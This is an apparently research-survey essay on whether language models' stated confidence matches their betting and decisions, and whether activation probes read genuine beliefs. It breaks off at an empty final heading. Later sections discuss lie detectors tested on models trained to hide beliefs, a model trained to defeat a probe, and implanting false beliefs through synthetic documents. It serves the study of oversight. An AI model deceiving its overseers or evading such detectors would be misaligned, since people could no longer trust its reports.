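Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bet in line with their own confidence. Another version of the study is titled *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and had opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers measured each model's confidence in two ways, by asking it for a number and by using its next-token probabilities. They then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet from a limited sum.

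Suppose the market's probability is 40% and the model's is 55%. A ticket that costs 40p and pays £1 is then worth 55p to the model, so it should bet that the event will happen. If its goal is to have as much money as possible on average, it should stake everything. In other runs the goal was to maximise the average logarithm of its money, which counts large losses more heavily. If $c$ is the model's credence and $m$ is the market's lower probability, the best share of its money to stake is then

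$$\frac{c - m}{1 - m}$$

which is 25% in this case.

Most of the models could bet correctly in simple cases such as a fair coin, but they did badly on the Metaculus questions. With the logarithmic goal, most models' stakes were further from the best ones, on average, than if they had never bet. A model might just be poor at calculating stakes, so Pal and colleagues also checked which side it took. No model's choice of side matched its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models took the wrong side more often than not.

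The prompt described the market as fair, and a sensible forecaster who learns that others put an event at 40% will often lower her own estimate of 55% somewhat. She should still bet on the same side unless she comes to agree with the market exactly, in which case neither side has an advantage.

The bets were also far from random. A model usually took the same side whichever goal it had, with a correlation of roughly 85–90%. Some stable factor other than the confidence the researchers had measured was producing the bets, perhaps a different credence or a habit such as backing whichever outcome the market favoured.

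The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss the belief that guides a model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. Pal and colleagues suspect that both explanations are partly true. In another experiment, they told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should keep its high-confidence answers more often than its low-confidence ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 for this consistency and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

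The consistency score also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. It averaged 0.61 when they used the frequency of sampled answers and 0.36 when they used stated confidence, although the two measures were about equally well calibrated. A confidence measure can therefore be well calibrated without reliably predicting what a model will do.

The betting experiment used imaginary money. Letting an agent trade with somebody's real savings would not obviously give it a reason to care about losing them, since its goal would still come from its training and instructions. Real trading would be informative mainly because the agent would place bets as part of a longer task instead of answering a test question.

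Models also seem to answer too often when the stated penalty for a mistake is high. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly kept answering under high penalties. The models would have lost far fewer points if an observer had used their stated confidence to decide when they should abstain.

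A model's stated confidence may measure how firmly it has settled on its answer. Kumaran (2026) argues for this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using a two-stage experiment in which models could abstain. The stated confidence could still help an observer guess which answers are right, if models are usually most committed to their right answers. But it would not be a degree of belief that the answer is right, and there would be less reason to expect the model's bets to follow it.

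### Testing a report without knowing what the model wants

Pal and colleagues could call a bet mistaken only because they told the model what to maximise and assumed it complied. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that do not rely on this assumption. The researchers ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They also know whether the patient has the condition.

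The sufficiency condition requires the reported probability to include all the information about the outcome that affects the model's decision. Suppose the model reports 30% for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 30% is its credence in every case, whatever leads it to treat these patients differently should be unrelated to who is ill, so the disease should be about equally common in both groups. If 18 of the 40 have it (45%) but only 12 of the 60 do (20%), the decisions contain information that the reports left out. The test does not require the reports to be accurate. A model that reported 60% for all 100 patients and made the same decisions would fail for the same reason.

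Their other condition, monotonicity, is that the model's decisions must follow the probability it reports. With two options, this simply means that the model should become more likely to diagnose the disease as its reported probability rises. When the model can also defer the decision, the researchers need a more general rule to cover the third option.

They derive one from a loose account of rationality. Let $v_a(p)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ for an agent with credence $p$. The agent picks each action with some probability $q_a$, and its probabilities maximise

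$$\sum_a q_a\,v_a(p) - C(q)$$

Here $C$ is a convex function that penalizes some mixtures of actions more than others. It can represent carelessness, unobserved influences on the agent's preferences or a reluctance to depart from a default. If $C$ is zero, the agent always takes the best action. With a suitable $C$, it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes another, especially one that is nearly as good.

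Now compare the agent's choice probabilities $q$ at a credence of $p$ with its choice probabilities $q'$ at a higher credence $p'$. At $p$, the agent does at least as well with $q$ as it would with $q'$, and at $p'$ it does at least as well with $q'$ as with $q$. Adding these two inequalities cancels $C$ and leaves

$$(p' - p)\sum_a (q'_a - q_a)\,d_a \ge 0$$

where $d_a$ is how much better action $a$ is when the patient has the disease than when he does not. As the reported probability rises, the model's choices must therefore shift overall towards actions that are relatively better for the sick. Suppose $d$ is 1 for diagnosing, 0 for ruling out and 0.4 for deferring. A model that defers 20% of the time and otherwise rules the disease out has an average $d$ of 0.08. If at a higher reported probability it diagnoses 10% of patients, defers on 60% and rules the disease out in 30%, the average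 rises to 0.34, as it should. The researchers do not have to know $d$, because a computer searches for values that make the average rise, and the model fails only if there are none.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both conditions, monotonicity and sufficiency, if and only if some nearly rational agent has the reported probabilities as its credences and makes decisions statistically identical to the model's. Monotonicity lets one construct utilities and a function $C$ that produce the observed choice probabilities, and sufficiency ensures that nothing else connects the choices with the disease. If a model meets both conditions, no further test of the same data could show that its reports are not credences.

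The proof assumes that utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease. Without this assumption, an observer could explain any decision by saying that the model wanted to make that decision for that patient. The assumption also rules out a model that gives more weight to a missed case in a younger patient, though many doctors would think that weighting reasonable.

Passing the tests is sometimes weak evidence. An agent that reports and acts at random meets sufficiency, and also weak monotonicity, because its choice probabilities never change. Strict monotonicity is more demanding because it requires choice probabilities to shift whenever the agent's reports do. A sufficiently clever liar could pass both tests.

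### What the decisions added to the reports

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two reasoning levels (minimal and high) on four diagnostic tasks, each with 200 patients. The tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test. To measure by how much, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each patient's condition from the reported probability alone, and then from the reported probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the average squared error by 15% for Llama and by 5–6% for the other three settings. The reduction was small on average for the strongest models, but in the heart disease task it was between 10% and 22% for every model. Recalibrating the reported probabilities did not eliminate it.

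Most of the decisions moved in the right direction. They were strictly monotone in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and consistent with weak monotonicity in another 6. Only Llama on childhood fever clearly violated weak monotonicity. No model was strictly monotone on diabetes, the weakest task.

These failures show that the reported probability is not exactly the credence behind the decisions, but there may still be such a credence. Suppose a model's credences for 100 patients range from 20% to 40%, but it reports them all as 30% because it rounds. Its decisions will then reveal differences in risk that its reports hide, so it will fail the sufficiency test even though a single credence about each patient guides both the report and the decision. A mentalist would expect some failures of this kind from any imperfect report.

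Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities fitted one another. Suppose a model says that 40% of patients like this one have high blood sugar, and that the probability of disease is 50% for those who do and 10% for those who don't. Before it learns the patient's blood sugar, it should say 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. This is the law of iterated expectation, which in general requires that

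$$P(\theta \mid x) = \sum_j P(\theta \mid x, B_j)\,P(B_j \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ is the disease, $x$ is the record so far and the $B_j$ are the possible results of learning something more. The models usually broke this law by much more than statistical predictors trained on the same kind of data did. The models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here.

This makes sense if the tests measure different things. A person can sincerely hold several inconsistent probabilities and act on each of them. Pal and colleagues found a related weakness in how models revise their estimates. When given more measurements from a patient's record, every model except GPT-4o predicted diabetes less accurately than before.

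### One number behind sixteen answers

If reports are imperfect, it may be better to treat them as one sign of a belief among several. Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single unobserved number for each case, a latent belief, could account for a model's answers to 16 different prompts. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease; Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies from what everyone says; and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

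In three of the 16 prompts, the model had to say how likely something was, once as a number, once as a range, and once in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it had to make a decision. One of these was an open question about what to do, and the other 12 were four decision problems, each presented in three ways that a neutral maximiser of expected utility would treat as the same. The table below shows these problems for the 70-year-old man. In the last column, the model's credence that he has the disease is assumed to be 0.15.

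| Screen if the probability is at least | A missed case is how many times as bad as a needless screening | Bet on the disease | Consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | win 2 points or lose 1 | decline |
| 20% | 4 | win 4 points or lose 1 | decline |
| 10% | 9 | win 9 points or lose 1 | accept |
| 5% | 19 | win 19 points or lose 1 | accept |

In the third row, the bet is worth 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points. In the version about errors, leaving the man unscreened has an expected loss of 1.35 and screening him has an expected loss of 0.85, so the difference is also 0.5. In the second row, the bet is worth −0.25 points. A model with a credence of 0.15 should therefore say no in the first two rows and yes in the last two, however the question is framed. If it accepts at 10% in the first column but turns down the bet at 9 to 1, the framing has changed its answer.

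Real models are less tidy than this, so Smolin and Wilder allow for chance. If $z$ is the latent belief about a case, the probability that the model says yes to decision $j$ is given by

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$. The constant $\beta_j$ says how sharply the choice depends on the belief. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when $\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$, and the value of $z$ at that point is its fitted threshold. The reported probability follows a separate rule:

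$$a_{\text{prob}} \mid z \sim \text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\,(1-z)\phi\big)$$

This is a bell-like or skewed spread of values between 0 and 1 whose average is $z$, and a larger $\phi$ makes it narrower.

Suppose that for the bet at 9 to 1 a model has $\beta = 2$ and a fitted threshold of 10%, which is the correct threshold for those odds. With $z = 0.15$, it accepts the bet 72% of the time. Another model might have the same $\beta$ but a threshold of 20% whenever the prompt mentions betting, and it would accept only 33% of the time. Its answers about betting and screening would look incoherent together, but an observer who knew about the higher threshold could still predict them from one number.

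To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants on some cases. For each new case, they then inferred $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, or inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the three answers. They scored the predictions by the fraction of pairs of cases put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

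The researchers also tested the statistical model with a second latent number for each case and, separately, with more flexible curves instead of straight lines. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. The second number should have improved them if a language model based its bets on one estimate and its medical advice on another.

Good predictions of order are limited evidence of belief, because the number that predicts a model's choices may not be a degree of belief. If every answer about kidney disease depended only on the patient's age, a single number would predict them all, but that number might just be the age. Predictions about new kinds of stakes are harder to explain this way. Smolin and Wilder fitted a version of their model to two of the three framings and predicted choices in the third, then did the same with the three domains. For the best models, the predictions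 stayed highly accurate even when both the framing and the domain were new. Knowing only that a model favours older patients for screening would not let an observer predict the odds at which it will bet that someone is a werewolf.

The prompts asked models to write out their reasoning before answering, which may explain some of this success. A model can write that the man's risk is about 15%, compare that with the 10% threshold, and recommend screening, so the written number guides its choice. That number may differ between runs of the reasoning, as Smolin and Wilder found. A behaviourist need not mind how the consistency comes about, but a mentalist will want to know whether the network had already made the estimate or formed it only in writing the number.

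Framing mattered most in weaker models, which often needed a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to recommend an equivalent screening. In the strongest models these differences largely disappeared, and the fitted thresholds were close to those in the prompts. For these models, the stated probability alone also achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The discouraging results of Pal and colleagues may therefore partly reflect the weaker models available to them, though they also used a different task and showed the models a market price.

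### Where the number gets its scale

Smolin and Wilder's method estimates that a language model is 15% confident that the man has the disease. This figure comes from the probability the model reports, not from its choices, because the method assumes that reports match the latent belief on average.

Without that assumption, the decisions alone cannot determine the numerical values of the latent beliefs. Doubling the odds of every latent belief, so that $\operatorname{logit}(z)$ becomes $\operatorname{logit}(z) + \ln 2$, and subtracting $\beta_j \ln 2$ from each $\alpha_j$ leaves the probability of every decision unchanged. Yet the man's 15% becomes 26%, and a fitted threshold of 10% becomes 18%. In the main analysis, the decisions determine how the model ranks the patients, and the reports are used to convert that ranking into probabilities.

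This does not undermine the prediction results, but it limits their use to a behaviourist, who wanted a credence that consists in choices. The credence fitted here depends partly on the model's reports. If a model reported half the odds it acted on for every patient, the fit would be just as good and every latent belief would be too low. The fitted thresholds would then fall below the stated ones in all three framings. But the same pattern would appear if the reports were right and the model was unusually inclined to screen, to bet and to vote people out.

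The stakes themselves could supply a scale instead. In the version that predicts new framings, the thresholds in the prompts enter directly:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)\big]$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the threshold that the prompt implies, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every prompt. An observer could drop the assumption about reports and rely on the known values of $\tau_j$ instead. If a model switches from no to yes between thresholds of 20% and 10% for one patient and between 10% and 5% for another, the distance between the thresholds indicates roughly how far apart its beliefs about the two patients are.

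The stakes do not determine $\alpha$. Doubling the odds of every belief and subtracting $\beta \ln 2$ from $\alpha$ still changes nothing the observer can see. Setting $\alpha$ to zero would settle this, but it assumes that the model takes the stated stakes at face value, and the observer cannot confirm that from the model's choices without already knowing its credence. Even the distances are uncertain if a model responds too weakly to the stakes, for instance by treating ratios of 4 and 9 as if they were 2 and 3.

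### Reading a belief from the switch point

An observer who knows the correct credence for a problem can check whether a model takes the stated costs at face value. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such problems in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case. The table contained enough information to work out the probability of a positive outcome. They asked for this probability in one conversation and for decisions in others, under nine pairs of costs with thresholds from 10% to 90%.

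If a model says yes at thresholds up to 30% and no from 40% upwards, its decisions imply a credence between 0.3 and 0.4. This inference works only if the model never switches back to yes as the threshold rises. A model that chose at random would meet this condition in about 2% of cases, since only 10 of the 512 possible sequences of nine answers satisfy it. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning met it every time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 met it in 82–90% of cases, depending on the number of features, and Qwen 3.6 met it in 45–71%.

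When a model's decisions had a single switch point, the researchers compared the credence it implied with the probability the model reported. The two agreed closely for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with reasoning, and less closely for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. This comparison favours the weaker models because it leaves out cases where their decisions implied no credence.

On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made the best decision at every threshold. If it had misjudged the costs, it would also have had to misjudge the probabilities by exactly the amount needed to compensate, which is hard to believe. So $\alpha$ is close to zero for this model in these problems, and we can fix the scale from its decisions without using its reports.

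In medical diagnosis, the error penalties that best fit GPT-5's choices often differed from those in its instructions, and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. A model may follow a table of penalties exactly for unlabelled cases, but fall back on its training about careful medicine when a patient is involved. An observer who uses the stated penalties as a scale for measuring belief has to assume that the model follows them as closely in medical cases as in unlabelled ones.

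Sun and colleagues also separate errors in a model's reported probability from failures to choose what that report implies. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and the penalty is 2 points for a false alarm and 8 for a miss. The average penalty is then 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for saying yes and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for saying no, so saying no loses 1 point relative to saying yes. If a model reports 0.15, its report implies saying no. If it does say no, the error in the report accounts for the whole loss. If it says yes, the total loss is zero, and the researchers record a belief loss of 1 and an "optimisation residual" of −1. A negative residual means the decision was better than the one the report implied, which can happen when the model uses one estimate to decide and gives another when asked.

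The residuals were close to zero in the strongest models and larger in some models that answered without reasoning. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the probability outright, it reliably chose the best action with reasoning, but without reasoning its choices matched that probability only 87–90% of the time. Some mismatches between belief and choice are therefore errors in applying the costs.

The most striking evidence against a single belief comes from training. Sun and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, either for reporting accurate probabilities or for making good decisions. In one task, it had to forecast hail from a description of the weather. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss, rewarding accurate probabilities cut the loss due to bad reports by 0.125, but cut the total loss from decisions made in a separate conversation by only 0.024. The model's decisions also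 agreed with its reports less often than before. Rewarding good decisions cut the total loss by 0.184, but cut the loss due to bad reports by only 0.020.

If the model's reports and decisions came from the same belief, improving that belief should improve both. A mentalist could reply that the training may have changed only how the model turns an internal estimate into a number or an action, just as someone can learn to quote better odds without changing her mind about the weather. Still, the result shows that, at least in a small model, accurate reports don't guarantee matching decisions.

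### A test that uses choices alone

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends tests that don't require the observer to know what is true or to assume particular utilities. The most relevant comes from the economists Echenique and Saito, who asked in 2015 when a finite set of investment choices could come from a single set of credences and a single utility function for money. The agent receives a budget and buys tickets, each of which pays £1 if a particular state of the world is the actual one. The observer varies the prices and never asks the agent to report a probability.

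Suppose one kind of ticket pays if the man has kidney disease and another pays if he does not. On Monday a disease ticket costs twice as much as a healthy ticket, and the model buys 30 disease tickets and 10 healthy ones. On Tuesday the prices are equal, and it buys 20 of each. It bought more disease tickets and fewer healthy ones when disease tickets were relatively expensive. If the model values each extra pound no more than the last, no single credence explains both days' purchases, though a change in credence between the days could.

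The test does not require knowing the agent's beliefs. An agent that maximises expected utility buys each kind of ticket until its credence in the state, multiplied by the value of one more pound in that state, is proportional to the price. An observer can compare purchases so that each state and each shopping trip appears equally often on both sides. The credences and budgets then cancel, leaving only the prices and the value of extra pounds. Under Echenique and Saito's axiom, the larger holdings must not have the higher prices overall in any such comparison. The purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if some credence and some utility of this kind explain them all.

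A pass-or-fail test is crude for a model that makes small mistakes, so Andrews adds a score. A comparison counts only if one holding is larger than the other by some margin, and the score is the smallest margin at which the violations disappear. In the example, the model would pass if the observer ignored differences of up to a third of the larger holding.

Andrews writes that, as of August 2026, nobody appears to have run tests of this kind on a language model. Other researchers have tested parts of the same standard. In 2023 Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 divided budgets more consistently than people did in similar experiments, including in choices that involved risk, although having only two goods at a time left fewer ways to be inconsistent. They tested whether some utility function could explain the choices, but not whether a single credence could as well. In 2026 Tak and colleagues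 tested models against the axioms of expected utility and found that the models were averse to unknown probabilities, but did not test credence and utility jointly either.

An observer could also use purchases of this kind to answer the question about scale. If an agent values money equally in both states, it will buy the same number of each ticket when the prices match its credences. A model that bought equal numbers when disease tickets cost 15p and healthy tickets cost 85p would, on this reasoning, have a credence of 0.15, whatever it said when asked and however it weighed a missed diagnosis. The observer would have to change the prices to check that the model was not splitting its purchases evenly out of habit. She would still be assuming that a pound is worth as much to the model when the man is ill as when he is well. Echenique and Saito have a version of their axiom without this assumption,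 but then the purchases no longer determine a unique credence, for the same reason that choices about taxi rides could not distinguish Ann from Bob.

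## Whether a probe reads belief or something correlated with it

Reading a credence from a model's activations, unlike inferring it from choices, requires no assumption about what the model wants. But the researcher has to assume that her probe has found the model's belief and not some property that usually accompanies it. Most objections to probes concern evidence, so a mentalist can accept them and still hold that credences are internal states. The objection about numerical scale goes further, because answering it requires saying what would make an internal state a credence of 0.7 and not 0.9.

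### Sentences containing "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on LLaMA 30B. They trained probes on labelled sentences about animals, cities, companies and similar topics, then tested them on sentences about scientific facts. The probes classified 81–83% of these correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated the test sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing.

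A probe that ignored "not" would classify a negated sentence the same way as the original. It would therefore misclassify the negation of every sentence it got right, and would score 17–19% on the negated sentences. The actual probes scored between that and chance. Their training sentences contained hardly any negations, so a probe could do well in training by detecting something like a familiar pairing of "earth" and "sun". Levinstein and Herrmann also trained new probes on the unnegated facts and on 550 negated sentences about companies. Even these probes classified only 53–60% of the negated facts correctly.

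Better methods can largely fix the failure on negations. *Truth is Universal* starts from that failure and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. More capable models also seem to represent truth more consistently across negation than weaker ones. The 2023 results are therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss probes, although researchers can fix only the failures they think to test for.

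Probes face a harder test when a model says the opposite of what it believes. AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the models trained for such tests did not verifiably hold the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, which makes earlier successes and failures hard to interpret. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) therefore used 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. For comparison, it also used 31 models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, that lied because a prompt gave them a motive.

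On the prompted lies, all four of Cooney's detectors did better with more capable models. Two were probes and a third used output probabilities, and all three did much worse on the models trained to hide a belief. The fourth, a judge that read the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but this was partly because Cooney's method of verifying the hidden beliefs favoured models whose reasoning revealed them. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

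Other kinds of detector also have trouble with unfamiliar cases. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on lies told by open-source models, and found that on new kinds of lie the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies. A developer can also train a model to defeat a particular probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports one such model and recommends using a probe's readout only alongside other checks.

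### Whatever is most prominent

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe, without labels, to give probabilities for "Yes" and "No" that add up to 1 and lie far apart. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet both conditions perfectly, so meeting them does not show that a probe detects knowledge.

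The proof is short. Suppose the questions are about patients with kidney disease, and a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the patient's surname begins with a vowel. For other patients it does the reverse. For a patient called Evans the loss is

$$\big[1 - (1 - 0)\big]^2 + \min\{1,\,0\}^2 = 0$$

and it is also zero for a patient called Jones. The probe has the lowest possible loss, but it knows nothing about kidneys.

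This shows that such a probe is possible, but not that training would find it. The feature that training finds depends on what stands out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues added features that would stand out. They asked Chinchilla-70B whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and in many runs it perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

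As a more realistic test than adding the word "banana", they next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes predicted her opinion accurately and the tone of the review poorly. For a model further trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. In another experiment, Alice never stated a view about the text in question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes then gave her wrong answer about companies while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in the random numbers from which training started.

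When the prompt says that Alice thinks a review is positive and then ends with "positive", a probe could be detecting only that the two words match. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't claim that the probes found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann had also found a probe that picked up a feature other than truth, though they had not planted one in the data. When they applied contrast-consistent search to plain sentences and their negations, the loss was very low but accuracy was only 50–57%. At one layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, although only about half of each were true. It had learned to recognise "not", despite a step in the method meant to remove the difference between the two groups.

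Adding more laws of probability to the training would not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that the probabilities of "this is true and commonly believed" and "this is false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. The method's inventors hoped that only a few features would behave like beliefs, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs may be fairly consistent.

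A more promising reply is to combine both kinds of training. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets with these difficulties to test existing methods. The accompanying post, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, suggests finding several candidate probes on hard questions without labels, then using easy labelled questions to choose the truthful one. That would eliminate the probe for surnames, but not a probe for what experts believe if the experts are right about all the easy questions.

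### What the labels add

A probe trained on labels learns to predict the labels, which contain the researcher's knowledge as well as the model's. Suppose she labels 10,000 patient records by whether the patient had kidney disease. The model's activations encode each patient's age, because the record states it. The probe can learn from the labels that older patients are more often ill, and will then estimate risk quite well, even if the model has never connected age with kidney disease. Yamin and colleagues give this as a reason to be cautious about treating a probe's output as the model's belief.

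Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a forecaster who relies on her uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, and the forecaster, who is paid for accuracy, learns to reverse whatever he says. Her forecasts are based entirely on his advice but are the opposite of what he believes.

Researchers also have to use sentences whose truth is settled, so they can include "Tripoli is a city in Libya" but not the claim that a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment. Nearly every true sentence in such a collection is also widely believed and easy to verify, so a probe for either of those properties would pass the usual tests. It might even score better than a probe for truth. For example, one of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences says that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but, as Levinstein and Herrmann note, not unambiguously true.

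One check is to train a second probe on another program's encoding of the same text, as Gilg and colleagues did for preferences. If the second probe predicts the labels equally well, the first probe's success is weak evidence about the model. A more direct check would use sentences that the model believes but the researcher knows are false. These are hard to identify because, according to Farquhar and colleagues, nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we know. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model a false belief themselves.

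### Implanted beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a false report about a recent event, while others contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared stating the claim in the prompt, editing the model's parameters directly, and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on machine-written articles, textbooks and papers that treat the claim as true. For each claim they used 40,000 such documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

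They then measured belief using behaviour and probes. One false claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the true figure is 350°F. To see whether a model would act on this claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false or by having another model argue with it over four turns.

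Direct editing worked poorly throughout. With synthetic documents, the two measures agreed for most of the plausible claims. The model used the claim in related tasks and defended it in argument, and linear probes indicated that it represented the claim much as it represented genuine knowledge. This is evidence against the worry about labels, because the researchers knew that the claims were false. But it doesn't show that the probes read belief. They could have been detecting that the model's training documents asserted a claim, since any belief produced by training on synthetic documents comes with that assertion.

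For claims in the prompt, the behavioural tasks and the probes gave different results. The model wrote code and made estimates as if cakes baked at 450°F, but it represented the claim internally in a different way from genuine knowledge. An observer who looked only at the tasks would have ascribed a belief that the probes did not support. But the model also often abandoned the claim under pressure, so a behaviourist who also counted those responses would have agreed with the probe results.

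Results were more mixed for claims that contradicted basic science. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find what was wrong with a text that asserted it. The model's representations of such claims also differed from those of genuine knowledge. These results fit the suggestion in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. If so, a probe and a betting test could disagree without either being mistaken, because they might measure different tendencies.

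Another experiment found almost the reverse disagreement. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim placed between the markers, and tested it on claims that were not in the training data. On simple questions, the original model followed the claim without citing the prompt in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

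Researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the model's middle layers into the words they are pushing the model towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared strongly when the original model processed an answer that relied on a false claim, but in the trained model they appeared no more than for a true claim. Yet when a user asked whether it was sure and then cited authorities against it, the trained model gave up its claims more readily than models that had each learned one claim from synthetic documents.

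The internal evidence therefore suggested belief more strongly than the behaviour did. One explanation is that the model believed the claims but not firmly, since people also abandon sincere beliefs when someone cites an authority. The lens could not have detected weak belief, because it is used to find signs that the model takes a claim to be false, and a model with a credence of 0.6 might show as few of those signs as one with a credence of 0.95.

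Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for following a claim without naming the prompt as its source. This raised its scores on several behavioural tests but made those scores harder to trust, because the training rewarded much the same behaviour the tests measured.

### When a reading changes during a conversation

Suppose a probe reads 0.8 for a claim at the start of a conversation and 0.4 after the user objects to it. The model may have become less confident in the claim, or the probe may now be picking up the user's opinion, as Farquhar and colleagues' probes may have picked up Alice's. Or the model may still believe the claim but now represent truth along a different direction, which the probe doesn't measure.

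The model's answers do not show which of these happened. Qi and Lerman found that attributing weak evidence against a health claim to a more authoritative source was enough to move models' stated positions further. A probe could help show whether the model's own estimate had also moved, but only if the probe still worked at that point in the conversation. A researcher could check this by inserting simple, undisputed statements there, such as "Paris is in France", and fitting a new probe to them. If the new probe's direction matched the old one's, a change in how the model encodes truth would be a less likely explanation.

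There is no agreed standard for how a probe's reading *should* change. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a language model must follow Bayes' rule, or anything like it, to count as having beliefs. They note that philosophers disagree more about how beliefs should change over time than about whether they must be coherent at a single moment.

### Information that the model does not use

A model's activations contain much information that has no effect on what the model does. When a model reads a patient's record, the hospital's formatting might be easy to decode from the activations even if it made no difference to the model's advice. If one hospital treated most of the kidney patients, a probe could predict kidney disease from the formatting.

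To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers change the model's activations. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false. They compared its probabilities for "True" and "False" before and after changing the part of the activations that seemed to represent truth. If such changes systematically make the model's answers worse, the model was probably using that part.

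Such tests can produce both false positives and false negatives. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt the model, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of an equally large push in a random direction. A push that makes a model answer "False" about Paris might have changed only its tendency to say "False", in which case the route it gives a traveller would stay the same. If a push changes nothing, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. A second copy might explain why pushing along the preference direction changed Gemma's choices far more than Qwen's.

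Levinstein and Herrmann borrow a further condition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who requires that a representation be capable of error. If the beliefs a probe supposedly detected always matched the researcher's labels, even on questions that the model consistently got wrong in its answers and choices, the probe would probably be detecting the researcher's knowledge rather than the model's.

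### What a reading of 0.7 means

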